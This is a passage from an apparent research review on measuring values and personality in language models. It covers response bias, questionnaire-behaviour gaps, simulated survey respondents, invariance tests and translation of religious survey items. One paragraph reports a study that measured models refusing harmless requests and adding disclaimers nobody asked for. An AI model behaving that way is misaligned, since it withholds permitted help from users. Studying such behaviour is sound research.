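When all the items on a scale are forward-keyed, a shared bias makes them look as consistent as a shared trait would, but on a balanced scale the bias nearly cancels out of the average. Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 instruments (the five personality scales and 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking). In models, the average correlation between items fell almost linearly as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95, against −0.41 in people). Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items. On balanced scales, the correlation between items was about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one task. The pattern held across ten ways of asking the questions, and difficulty with negated statements did not explain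 it.

The bias seems unlikely to come from models learning to be agreeable in training, because some models lean toward low numbers and others toward high ones. Size made little difference among the open-weight models. The proprietary models were less biased, with an average bias of 0.23 across instruments, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues questioned these models in April and May 2026, when the newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.4. Later models may do better, though ten proprietary models are too few for a firm estimate of the trend.

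None of the 29 instruments concerned religion or values. The size of the bias also depends on the subject, since it was larger for risk than for personality, so the figures above cannot be carried over to questions about God. But the design of the value questionnaires gives reason for concern. Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items. A model that leans toward high numbers will therefore appear to hold all the values strongly. The usual way of scoring this questionnaire gives some protection, because researchers subtract a respondent's average over all the items from each value score:

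(trait + bias) − (average trait + bias) = trait − average trait

A bias that shifts every item's score equally does not affect how a model ranks the items. Reporting that a model ranks benevolence above tradition is therefore safer than reporting that it values benevolence more than the French do.

The Inglehart–Welzel map has no such correction. On its traditional–secular axis, a high number for the importance of God counts as traditional, and a high number for whether abortion is justifiable counts as secular. A preference for high numbers would partly cancel out on this axis, but only by chance, and one item of each kind is too few to measure that preference.

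### A dimension shared by unrelated questionnaires

A response bias does not depend on the content of the items. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found a tendency that seems to depend on content, although not in the way the questionnaires' designers intended. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including anxiety, empathy, inner speech and belief in conspiracies. They reduced each questionnaire to one score, based on the main way the models' answers differed, and ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%.

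The study's explanation is that models differ in how readily they attribute experiences to themselves. Models with high scores on the component agreed more with statements about feelings, sensations and other inner states. When told to answer as a typical human, models disagreed less with one another on many of these items. A score built from the items on which disagreement shrank correlated at 0.86 with the component. Three raters who did not know the hypothesis also rated how much each item concerned inner life and how socially desirable it was. Agreement with an item was more strongly associated with a high component score the more the item concerned inner life, and with a low score the more socially desirable it was.

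The rated properties together explained only 22.1% of the differences between items, so most of the component's meaning remains unknown. Plisiecki and colleagues also did not separate out a preference for high or low numbers, which would affect answers to many questionnaires. This preference cannot be the whole explanation, because it would shift agreement with every item in the same direction, and models with high scores agreed more with an item about being emotionally overwhelmed but less with one about loneliness.

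The component does not look like a characteristic that a company gives its models. Scores ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, and two models from the same company, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro, were 11.76 apart, nearly two thirds of that range.

This matters for religion because many of the survey items assume that the respondent has a life and experiences. Examples are "How important is God in your life?" and the Duke index item about experiencing the presence of the Divine. A model that avoids claiming inner experience might give low answers to both and score as secular for a reason unrelated to religion. Researchers could test this conjecture by checking whether the models with the lowest religiosity scores also deny ever feeling dizzy or sad. Asking the model how an average human being would answer probably weakens the effect.

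### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

Even a questionnaire with an odd factor structure would be useful if its scores predicted what a model does. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this for Schwartz's ten values and the Big Five in eight open-weight models. The test used five ready-made replies to each of 104 real queries, which included requests for opinions and dilemmas about family and friends. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking, and a reply counted as expressing a value if people who held that value tended to identify with it. Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each model was to write each reply and ranked the values accordingly.

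Rankings from the 40-item and 21-item versions of Schwartz's questionnaire correlated at 0.74 on average. Rankings from the replies correlated at only 0.31 with the longer version and 0.28 with the shorter one. A mismatch between the questionnaires and the replies does not seem to explain these low correlations, because people's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with.

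Song and colleagues attribute much of the consistency of questionnaire answers to the wording of the items. An item about having a forgiving nature, for example, practically names the trait it measures. When asked which value or trait an item was about, the models did well on the established questionnaires (average F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect) and very poorly on the queries with their replies (0.09). The researchers then rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, changing "Is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation in a model's answers that depended on which trait or value an item measured fell from 49% to 24% for personality and from 53% to 43% for values, though the drop for values could be chance (p = 0.078).

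Scores based on ready-made replies are noisy because the probability a model assigns to a text depends on its length and style as well as on the values it expresses, and noise alone lowers correlations. Adjusting for length did not close the gap between the two methods. Still, the study measured which of five given replies a model favoured, and the model might have written something else if left to answer freely.

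Jung and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour on tasks closer to ordinary use. They compared sexism scores with gender stereotypes in reference letters the models wrote, racism scores with differences in the neighbourhoods the models recommended to Black and white users, and scores on a moral questionnaire with the advice the models gave on dilemmas. Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another, as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47). But the scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour on the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet it filled letters for women with praise for their warmth and generosity.

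Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. That seems plausible, and questions about religious groups could have the same effect. The correlations are also imprecise, because with 16 models a correlation must be larger than about 0.5 to differ reliably from zero. A single task per questionnaire may also miss the relevant behaviour. The results are therefore better evidence against a strong positive relation than for a negative one.

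Perhaps these studies failed because human traits are the wrong terms for describing models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five value factors for models that partly overlap with Schwartz's values. Its social responsibility factor correlated at 0.65 with benevolence, and its risk-taking factor at −0.78 with security. Its rationality factor correlated below 0.5 with all of Schwartz's values.

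For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers yielded five factors, which Contreras calls responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The same factors reappeared when the answers were split in half and when each model's runs were averaged, so they reflect differences between models. Alpha was at least 0.93 on every factor. This does not rule out response bias, even though about half of the items were reverse-keyed, because Contreras scored each item in the direction of its loading rather than the direction intended when writing it.

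To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 on the same five traits. Three language models rated all the replies. The table shows how models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings, and how the human ratings correlated with the three models' ratings.

| Factor | Self-description and human ratings | Human ratings and model ratings |
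|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Human vocabulary cannot be the only reason that questionnaires predict so little, and guardedness shows this most clearly. Human ratings of guardedness were fairly reliable and agreed with those of the model judges, but the models' self-descriptions did not predict them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average. Self-descriptions predicted verbosity somewhat better, but with 25 models even that correlation is uncertain (95% interval −0.18 to 0.70).

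Contreras also found that self-described responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from language models used as judges, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who validates a value questionnaire against another model's judgement could therefore get a good result that human readers would not confirm.

### Where questionnaires have worked

Some results are more positive. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave two Big Five inventories and 11 related tests to 18 models. They used 1,250 prompt variations, combining 50 short self-descriptions with different instructions and answer scales. They counted a trait as validly measured only if the answers passed every check. For instance, the two inventories' scores for the same trait had to agree, and agree clearly more than their scores for different traits. By Jung and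 colleagues' count, eight of the 18 models showed high reliability and validity, and the evidence was stronger for larger models with instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests). Serapio-García and colleagues could also raise or lower a trait through nine levels by adding adjectives to the prompt, and these changes carried over into social media posts the models wrote.

Response bias does not easily explain this, because the longer inventory was the 300-item one that Meyer and colleagues used, which has nearly equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. But Serapio-García and colleagues used each prompt variation for all the tests, so a wording that biased answers would have done so in several tests at once. Requiring lower correlations between different traits partly guards against this.

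*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) has the best result for values. In Schwartz's theory, values form a circle in which neighbours, such as self-direction and stimulation, tend to go together, and opposites, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. Rozen and colleagues had six models complete the 57-item questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts. They plotted the 19 values on a plane, with strongly correlated values close together, and measured how far the plot differed from the same plot for people in 49 cultural groups. The table gives the range of this difference across models and two temperatures, where zero is a perfect match.

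| What the prompt added to the questionnaire | Departure from the human diagram |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| A title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| A short persona the model had written | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| A value that matters to the person | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The last prompt had the model answer as a person who, for example, obeys all rules and laws. This raised the score for the named value. It also raised the scores for neighbouring values and lowered those for values on the opposite side of the circle, though the prompt gave no instructions about either. The models had evidently learned which values go together in people. But with the plain questionnaire, the answers hardly varied or were inconsistent for the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model cannot be treated as an individual with a coherent set of priorities.

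### What would reconcile the findings

Much of the conflict arises because the studies varied different things. Rozen and colleagues and Serapio-García and colleagues varied the person a model had to imitate, while Meyer and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied the model. As the example of the two religious statements showed, answers can follow a human pattern within each model even when a preference for high or low numbers accounts for most of the differences between models. A model may accurately reproduce a devout person's answers without being devout or secular itself.

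The behavioural results may fit the same account. When a prompt describes someone as extremely talkative, the model has that description both when it answers the questionnaire and when it writes a post, so the answers and the post should agree. Without a persona, the model's score and behaviour share a cause only if training has produced one. This account does not explain why Sühr and colleagues, who also used personas, found no human factor structure. They tested different models on a different questionnaire, and Serapio-García and colleagues examined factor structure only in an exploratory analysis. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

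Researchers could settle much of this question by giving a balanced set of religious items to many current models, each answering both by default and under many personas, and estimating the loadings separately within and between models. They would also collect ordinary text under the same prompts. If the loadings resembled human ones only within models, the questionnaire would be measuring the role in the prompt. To show a trait of the model, the default answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items would have to correlate negatively across models, as they do across people, and the scores would have to predict what the models write without an assigned role.

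## Models answering as members of a group

Researchers can create a sample from one language model by giving it several hundred descriptions of people and having it answer the questionnaire once as each person. Many authors call the result a silicon sample. The simulated respondents differ from one another, so researchers can estimate loadings and intercepts from their answers and then run multi-group confirmatory factor analysis with real people as one group and simulated people as the other. *Position* (2025) describes this comparison as a way to test invariance between people and models.

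Passing this test would support only the claim that the model reproduces how people of those descriptions answer, and would not be evidence about any values of the model's own. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, ran the test in four studies and also report a colleague's objection to it. All the simulated respondents come from one model with fixed parameters, so the statistics treat random variation in its output as differences between individuals. The sample size is also arbitrary, because researchers can generate enough respondents to make even a trivial difference statistically significant.

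### Equal averages, unequal structure

Most comparisons of simulated and real groups look at one question at a time. An invented example shows what this misses. People answer yes or no to "I pray often" and "Religion matters to me", and two language models simulate the same population.

| | People | Loose simulation | Rigid simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Yes only to prayer | 10% | 25% | 0% |
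| Yes only to religion | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| No to both | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Total yes to each item | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation between the items | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

Both simulations match people perfectly on each item, so each would have an alignment score of 1 based on the Wasserstein distance. But in the loose simulation, knowing whether someone prays does not help predict whether religion matters to them. The rigid simulation contains only devout and indifferent people, with no one who prays out of habit or believes without praying.

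The standard invariance test can miss the second problem. The covariance of two yes-or-no items is the share of people who say yes to both minus the product of the two separate shares, which is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 in people and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the rigid simulation. Each item has a total variance of 0.25. If both loadings are 1, the covariance equals the variance of the trait, and the rest of each item's variance is error, which is 0.10 in people and 0 in the rigid simulation. The test allows the trait's variance to differ between groups, so on a longer scale of such items the rigid simulation would pass the tests of equal loadings and equal intercepts and fail only the test of equal error variances.

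### Invariance tests with British respondents

Cipriani and colleagues tested all four levels of invariance, including residual invariance. They compared about 300 British respondents per study with a similar number simulated by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each prompt told the model to impersonate someone of a given age and gender (and, in three of the studies, ethnicity), then presented the whole questionnaire. The researchers used three wordings of the prompt and averaged the answers to each item.

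The first two studies used existing scales measuring awareness of climate change in daily life and confidence in one's computer skills. For the other two, the researchers wrote new items about AI and chose among them by exploratory factor analysis of simulated answers before surveying people. The table shows CFI for the configural model, its change at each later step, and the conclusion Cipriani and colleagues reached.

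| Study | Configural | Equal loadings | Equal intercepts | Equal error variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Climate awareness | 0.894, fail | −0.041, fail | −0.091, fail | −0.762, fail |
| 2. Computer skills | 0.953, pass | −0.016, partial | −0.031, fail | −0.087, fail |
| 3. Shame and guilt about using AI | 0.980, pass | −0.008, pass | −0.011, pass | −0.961, fail |
| 4. Anxiety about AI | 0.962, pass | −0.006, pass | −0.007, pass | −0.559, fail |

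The study's abstract reports "consistent configural and metric invariance", which is more favourable than these results. Configural invariance held in three studies, but metric invariance clearly held in only two. "Partial" in Study 2 means that the change in RMSEA was acceptable but the change in CFI was not, rather than that the researchers freed some of the loadings. The scalar result in Study 3 falls just outside the researchers' own limit of 0.010, and they call it approximate.

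Simulations could match people's average scores without matching the structure of their answers, and vice versa. In Study 1, typical scores did not differ significantly between people and simulations on any of the four subscales, but the structure failed the first step of invariance testing. Studies 3 and 4 reached scalar invariance, but scores differed on two of three subscales in Study 3 and four of five in Study 4. Since the intercepts were equal or nearly so, these differences are reasonable evidence that the simulated population had the wrong average level of the traits.

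Cipriani and colleagues suggest that the new scales did better because models read items in a more standardised way, less affected by the peculiarities of one sample. Factor analysis of simulated answers may also favour items whose wording reveals which subscale they belong to. Song and colleagues found that models are good at recognising such items. The World Values Survey questions were not chosen based on how language models answer them, so Studies 1 and 2 are probably the better guide to the results those questions would produce.

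Study 2 also paired each simulated respondent with a real one of the same age and gender. Their scores on the same subscale correlated at only 0.20 to 0.34, and the correlations were not specific to the subscale. For example, simulated general computer skill correlated at 0.27 with real general skill and at 0.35 with real problem-solving. The simulated scores apparently reflected a broad trend by age and gender and little else. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge that one shouldn't expect high correlations, because two people of the same age and gender can differ a great deal.

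Comparing personas with each other also requires invariance between the simulated groups. Cipriani and colleagues tested this for simulated men and women, and the new scales were invariant at every level. In Study 1, however, CFI fell to 0.640 when the intercepts were constrained to be equal, so simulated men and women with the same awareness of climate change had different expected answers. Equal intercepts also lowered CFI by 0.021 in Study 2.

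None of the four studies compared cultures. All the real respondents lived in the United Kingdom, all the questionnaires were in English, and no prompt mentioned religion. Even a perfect result would not show whether simulated Jordanians resemble real Jordanians as closely as simulated Britons resemble real Britons.

### A comparison with simple statistics

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compares language models' simulations of survey respondents with a much simpler method. Without such a comparison, it is hard to judge how good a simulation is. The human data come from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items about organisational change, engagement with their work and their own performance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 language models the profiles of real respondents and combined six kinds of similarity into one score: answer distributions, correlations,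 reliability, indirect effects, demographic differences and factor structure.

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Best language model | 0.81 |
| Gaussian copula fitted to other respondents | 0.82 |
| Real answers of the 100 people the models imitated | 0.89 |

A Gaussian copula is a statistical formula that reproduces how often people choose each answer and how strongly the answers correlate, without any information about what the questions mean. It was fitted to real answers to the same questionnaire, which the best model's prompts may not have included. But models' answers still differed from human data when the prompts included examples of real people's answers or an explicit instruction to avoid bias.

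The simulated respondents used too little of the answer scale. Answers within one questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.79, against 1.19 for people. Their answers were also too coherent. Of seven indirect effects (where one trait influences another through a third) that were not significant in people, four were significant in the simulated data. A regression trained on simulated respondents predicted real ones worse than guessing the average for everyone (R² = −0.14, against 0.28 after training on people). For work engagement, 10 of the 37 models had factor loadings no more similar to the human ones than shuffling the items could produce.

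*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) calls the evidence on structure thin, but cites similar findings. Barrie and Cerina found that personas distort the covariances between beliefs even when the answers to each question look acceptable. Choi and colleagues found that simulated respondents exaggerate the link between believing misinformation and intending to share it. *Consequential Behaviour* recommends treating a structure cleaner than the human one as a failure. This is sensible, because a researcher who looked only at Cronbach's alpha would mistake the extra coherence for quality. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) includes loadings, factor correlations and invariance in a standard set of checks on matched human and simulated respondents.

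### Correlation patterns in the World Values Survey

Two studies of the World Values Survey compare correlations between answers instead of running the multi-group test. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), Williams, Weeber and colleagues simulated ten groups, including Germans, Latin Americans, women and conservatives, with the small model Phi-3. They compared persona prompting with OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model that its developers had trained on Reddit posts by members of each group. For each of 175 questions, they calculated the average answer of each group. They then correlated these ten averages for every pair of questions, once in the human data and once in the simulated data, and measured

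fidelity = correlation between the human and the simulated lists of correlations

With 175 questions, each list has 15,225 entries, one for each pair of questions. A fidelity of 1 means that the same pairs are correlated in both lists, regardless of the average answers.

| | Fidelity for questions | Fidelity for twelve broad topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
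| Human averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT came closer than persona prompting to the real distribution of answers for eight of the ten groups, but it was worse at reproducing which attitudes go together. A researcher who looked only at one question at a time would have chosen OpinionGPT and missed this weakness. OpinionGPT was, however, slightly closer to the human data on the size of the correlations.

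These correlations describe differences between groups, which is not quite what a factor model requires. The two religious items in the earlier example correlated across individuals, whereas these correlations are calculated across ten group averages. The groups also overlap, since a German woman counts in two of them. Williams and colleagues sampled the answers to each question separately, so they had no complete simulated questionnaires and could not calculate correlations across individuals. They also tested only one small model, and larger ones may do better.

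Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, did collect whole questionnaires. He put 143 questions to four small open-weight models in single conversations and treated each conversation as a respondent, without personas. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, for people across respondents and for a model across conversations, and compared the results:

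self-correlation distance = √(sum of (model correlation − human correlation)²)

The published values seem to have been rescaled, because they are too small to be raw sums over so many questions. Only their relative size is therefore informative. The table compares two of the models with the American data. Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering, with random sampling on.

| | Squared difference in average answers | Self-correlation distance | Overall strength of correlations |
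|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.022 | 1.62 | 2.80 |
| Llama 3 | 0.059 | 1.29 | 1.70 |
| Human populations | 0.009 to 0.069 | 0.64 to 0.95 | about 1.66 |

Mistral's averages were as close to those of Americans as some Western countries' averages are to one another. But its correlations were much stronger than human ones, as in the rigid simulation, and were farther from the American pattern than Iranians' were. The distance between Iranians and Americans, 0.95, was the largest between any two countries. Llama 3 matched the averages less closely than Mistral did, but it matched the correlations better. Across all set-ups, model-to-human distances ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1, exceeding the largest distance between any two countries.

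Some of that excess may be noise. A correlation estimated from 100 conversations has a standard error of about 0.1, compared with 0.03 for 1,200 people, and random errors in either direction add to the distance. Noise would not easily explain why Mistral's correlations were so much stronger than Llama's if Libovický ran both models equally often. Without personas, the correlations also reflect how strongly one answer in a conversation constrains the next.

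### Some countries are simulated better than others

Comparing personas cancels only the errors they share, and models make different errors for different countries. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 160 World Values Survey questions across 59 countries. They described each group by its country and two other characteristics, such as age and education, and scored how closely the model's distribution of answers matched the group's real distribution.

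Models simulated people in Europe, North America and Australia more accurately than people in Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy rose with national income, internet use and quality of government. GLM-4-9B had the best average accuracy, but it was also among the models whose accuracy varied more across countries. About 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis say they "trust completely" their family, while GLM-4-9B predicted around 40% for both. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than like real Iraqis.

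Measuring a model's cultural distance by comparing personas can therefore miss real differences between groups. A simulated gap of zero between Americans and Iraqis on this question would hide a real gap of at least 35 percentage points. However, part of the inequality may come from near-unanimous answers, because a model that spreads its predictions over several options will score badly wherever nearly everyone agrees.

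When Jian and colleagues gave models a group's real answers to three related questions, the models' accuracy in answering as that group generally rose and varied less across countries. For GLM-4-9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across countries fell from 4.9% to 2.6% of the mean when the questions were chosen with the best-known search method. Writing the prompt in the local language helped less consistently.

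A country label alone also carries some information. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of the European Social Survey in which adding the label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. But a correlation is unaffected by errors that shift all countries equally, and it can be high even if the simulated differences between countries are much too large or too small.

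### Personas built from values

Age, sex and nationality are only indirect clues to what a person believes. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, describe people by their values instead. They took real respondents' answers to the items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, turned each answer into a short phrase and gave the phrases to a model as a persona. The model then answered other questions from the survey, and the researchers averaged its answers across many personas for each country.

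They tested this in ten countries, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, with models from five families. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the average answers better than a country label or demographic personas did. The gains were largest for countries that are rare in training data, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to a value persona made only a modest difference, which suggests that the phrases already contained much of the relevant information.

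The result is less impressive for religion because the model had to predict answers to religious questions from the answer to a very similar one. The map includes the importance of God, and the test questions include the importance of religion, attendance at services and whether respondents call themselves religious. The method also turns the same answer into the same phrase in every country. A Jordanian and a Swede who both answer 7 to the God question may differ in how religious they are, but their personas will not reflect the difference. The method therefore assumes scalar invariance, which the map lacks.

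The simulated answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature spreads them out but pulls the average toward the middle of the scale, so Abels and colleagues adjusted each probability in a way that keeps the average fixed:

new probability of answer k ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(β × k)

Here k is the answer's number. A higher T spreads the answers more widely, and β is set to restore the original average. T was chosen for each question using only the other questions, and the resulting distributions came much closer to human ones.

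Abels and colleagues did not test correlations between answers, and this adjustment can't reliably correct them. It leaves each persona's expected answer to each question unchanged. If the answers are then drawn separately, the covariance between two questions stays the same while their variances grow, so the correlation shrinks. This would help a model whose answers are too strongly correlated but harm one whose answers are already too weakly correlated.

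*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) tries to build the factor structure of human answers into its simulated respondents. It fits a factor model to human answers, draws simulated people's trait scores from a distribution with the same means and covariances, and has a language model answer based on those scores. This makes the traits correlate as they do in people, but the answers may not. The method samples each answer according to its probability, because always taking the most likely one would remove the item-specific variation that factor analysis needs. Like value personas, it requires a human sample from the population in question.

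### Does a religious label prompt a stereotype?

When a prompt says someone is Muslim or Catholic, the model could reproduce the range of views within that group or give nearly every member the same typical opinion. The clearest evidence concerns political labels. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models with people on American and World Values Survey questions. Political views accounted for about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but for 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers and up to 67% in a model's.

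The paper calls this caricature and contrasts it with flattening, the loss of differences between groups. But a loss of variety within groups is enough to produce it:

share due to the label = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

If the variance is 1 between groups and 9 within them, the label accounts for 10% of the total variance. If a model reproduces the differences between groups exactly but its variance within groups falls to 0.5, that share rises to 67%. A high share therefore doesn't show that the model exaggerates the average difference between liberals and conservatives.

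Other results suggest that a large part of the problem is too little variation within groups. Williams and colleagues found that persona prompting reduced the spread of answers within all ten groups, even compared with the same model without a persona, and often produced the same answer every time. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only a person's job role in the prompt, the answers moved by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the difference of 0.46 in people. Changing only the education level moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44 in people. Neither shift looks like a marked exaggeration of the real difference between group averages.

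The most direct evidence on religion comes from *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026). They had two small models answer 31 World Values Survey questions as real American respondents, with religion as one of eight characteristics in the persona. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the real person's, without and with the persona. Random guessing would match about 27%.

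| Religion | Respondents (Llama 2) | Llama 2, without / with | Qwen3, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atheist" | 1,068 | 36.3 / 36.7 | 39.6 / 40.5 |
| Catholic | 530 | 38.0 / 37.2 | 38.8 / 39.5 |
| Protestant | 451 | 38.3 / 36.9 | 39.3 / 39.5 |
| Jewish | 46 | 37.3 / 36.8 | 40.4 / 39.8 |
| Buddhist | 27 | 34.7 / 36.0 | 40.9 / 38.3 |
| Muslim | 16 | 36.3 / 35.6 | 35.0 / 38.6 |
| Hindu | 14 | 41.4 / 39.6 | 41.2 / 42.9 |

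Personas made little difference in the large groups, and the changes in the small ones are too uncertain to interpret. The "atheist" group is almost half of the sample, far more than the share of Americans who deny that God exists, so it probably includes everyone without a denomination. If the prompts used the same label, many of these personas misdescribed the respondents' beliefs.

Exact matching also scores a stereotype higher than a realistic range of views. Suppose 60% of a religious group hold one opinion and 40% the other, and nothing else in the persona indicates which opinion a person holds. A model that always gives the majority opinion will match 60% of individuals, while a model that reproduces the real split will match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%.

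The simulated Iraqis were too divided, at least on family trust, where real Iraqis were nearly unanimous. A label can therefore produce too little agreement as well as too much. To isolate the effect of a religious label, researchers would have to change only the religion in the persona, then compare the spread of answers and the factor loadings within each religion with those of real members. The American survey included 16 Muslims, far too few for this comparison, so the human data would have to come from countries where each religion has many adherents.

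## Translation and the language of the question

Researchers who compare a model with Muslims, Hindus or Buddhists usually use answers that people gave in Arabic, Hindi or Thai to questions first written in English. They then have to choose a language for the model. If they choose English, the model and the people answer differently worded items. Using the respondents' language makes the wording match, but it may change the model's answers for reasons unrelated to the value or attitude being measured.

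### How translation changes an item

Some words have no exact equivalent in another language. English uses "prayer" for two things that Arabic speakers distinguish: *salat*, the ritual prayer that Muslims perform at set times, and *dua*, a personal request to God. An Arabic survey has to ask about one, the other or both, and the choice will affect how often people say they pray. Translation can also change a word's religious register. If "the Divine" is translated with a theological term, people may read the item as a question about doctrine, while an everyday word for God may lead them to describe a feeling.

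Translation can make an answer label stronger or weaker. In an invented example, people choose "very important" when their religiosity is above 1.0, but the translated label is closer to "extremely important", which raises the threshold to 1.5. If religiosity is normally distributed with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, the share choosing the top answer falls from 42% to 24%, even though religiosity hasn't changed.

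One World Values Survey question is narrower in German and Arabic than in English. The English version asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) points out that the German version asks about intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version about sex outside a formal or marital relationship. The table compares average answers to this question and a related one. The models' answers come from the same study and are averaged over prompts aimed at each country.

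| | Germans | Americans | Models, Germany | Models, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex before marriage | 8.52 | 6.72 | 7.87 | 7.29 |
| Casual sex | 4.57 | 5.78 | 6.10 | 6.64 |

Germans are more accepting than Americans of sex before marriage but less accepting of casual sex. The harsher German wording could explain the lower acceptance of casual sex, though Germans may also distinguish more sharply between the two. The models' answers show the same pattern. Survey designers sometimes change the meaning of religious items deliberately, as in the Taiwanese question about how often people "pray or light incense".

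A question can also be ordinary in one country and improper in another. The survey did not ask Egyptians about homosexuality, sex before marriage, prostitution or casual sex, and it did not ask Iranians about the last two. Researchers can still ask a model these questions in Arabic, but they have no Egyptian answers for comparison. Using only the remaining questions probably makes models look closer to Egyptians than they are, because the two would likely disagree on the missing ones.

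### Safeguards

Survey organisations such as the European Social Survey have two translators work independently. Differences between their versions show where the original is ambiguous or hard to translate. A team that includes the translators and specialists in survey design then compares the versions and settles on one wording. Interviewers pretest it on a small number of people, ideally asking them to explain in their own words what each question means.

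Back-translation is an older check in which someone who has not seen the original translates the translated question back into English. It can reveal a narrowed meaning, as in the German and Arabic versions of the casual sex item, but it misses problems that disappear when the text is put back into English. *Salat* and *dua* can both become "prayer", and a word-for-word translation of an English idiom can reproduce the original exactly even if it puzzled every respondent. A skilled back-translator may also repair a clumsy sentence without noticing. Back-translation also cannot show whether a religious term sounds natural or whether people find the question offensive.

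Religious scales have often had weaker checks than these. Toscanelli and colleagues found 16 earlier translations of the Duke University Religion Index, and none of the associated studies had tested measurement invariance. One project had tested six of the translations on samples of only 20 to 55 people. Toscanelli and colleagues developed their own Namibian versions in several steps, including expert panels.

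Even a careful translation is hard to evaluate, because the people who answer different versions usually differ in other ways. The Namibians who answered in English lived in and around the capital and had more education than those who answered in Oshiwambo or Khoekhoegowab. A difference in answers could therefore come from the wording or from the people. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning bilingual people to a version, although bilingual people may not be typical of either language group. Comparing versions is easier with models, because the same model can answer all of them.

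### Three effects of changing the language

When a model answers differently in Arabic than in English, the difference can have three sources:

change in answer = change in the item's meaning + effect of weaker competence + values associated with the speakers

The item may mean something else in Arabic. The model may also understand Arabic less well and so misread a negation or confuse the ends of the scale. Finally, asking in Arabic may make the model more likely to produce opinions that are common in Arabic texts. Researchers often hope to observe this third effect, but the raw difference contains all three. The formula also assumes that the effects are additive, which may not be true.

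Researchers can isolate the change in meaning by translating the Arabic wording literally back into English and asking that version too. The answers in this example are invented.

| Question about casual sex | Average answer |
|---|---|
| English original | 6.5 |
| Arabic wording, in English | 5.5 |
| Arabic wording, in Arabic | 4.0 |

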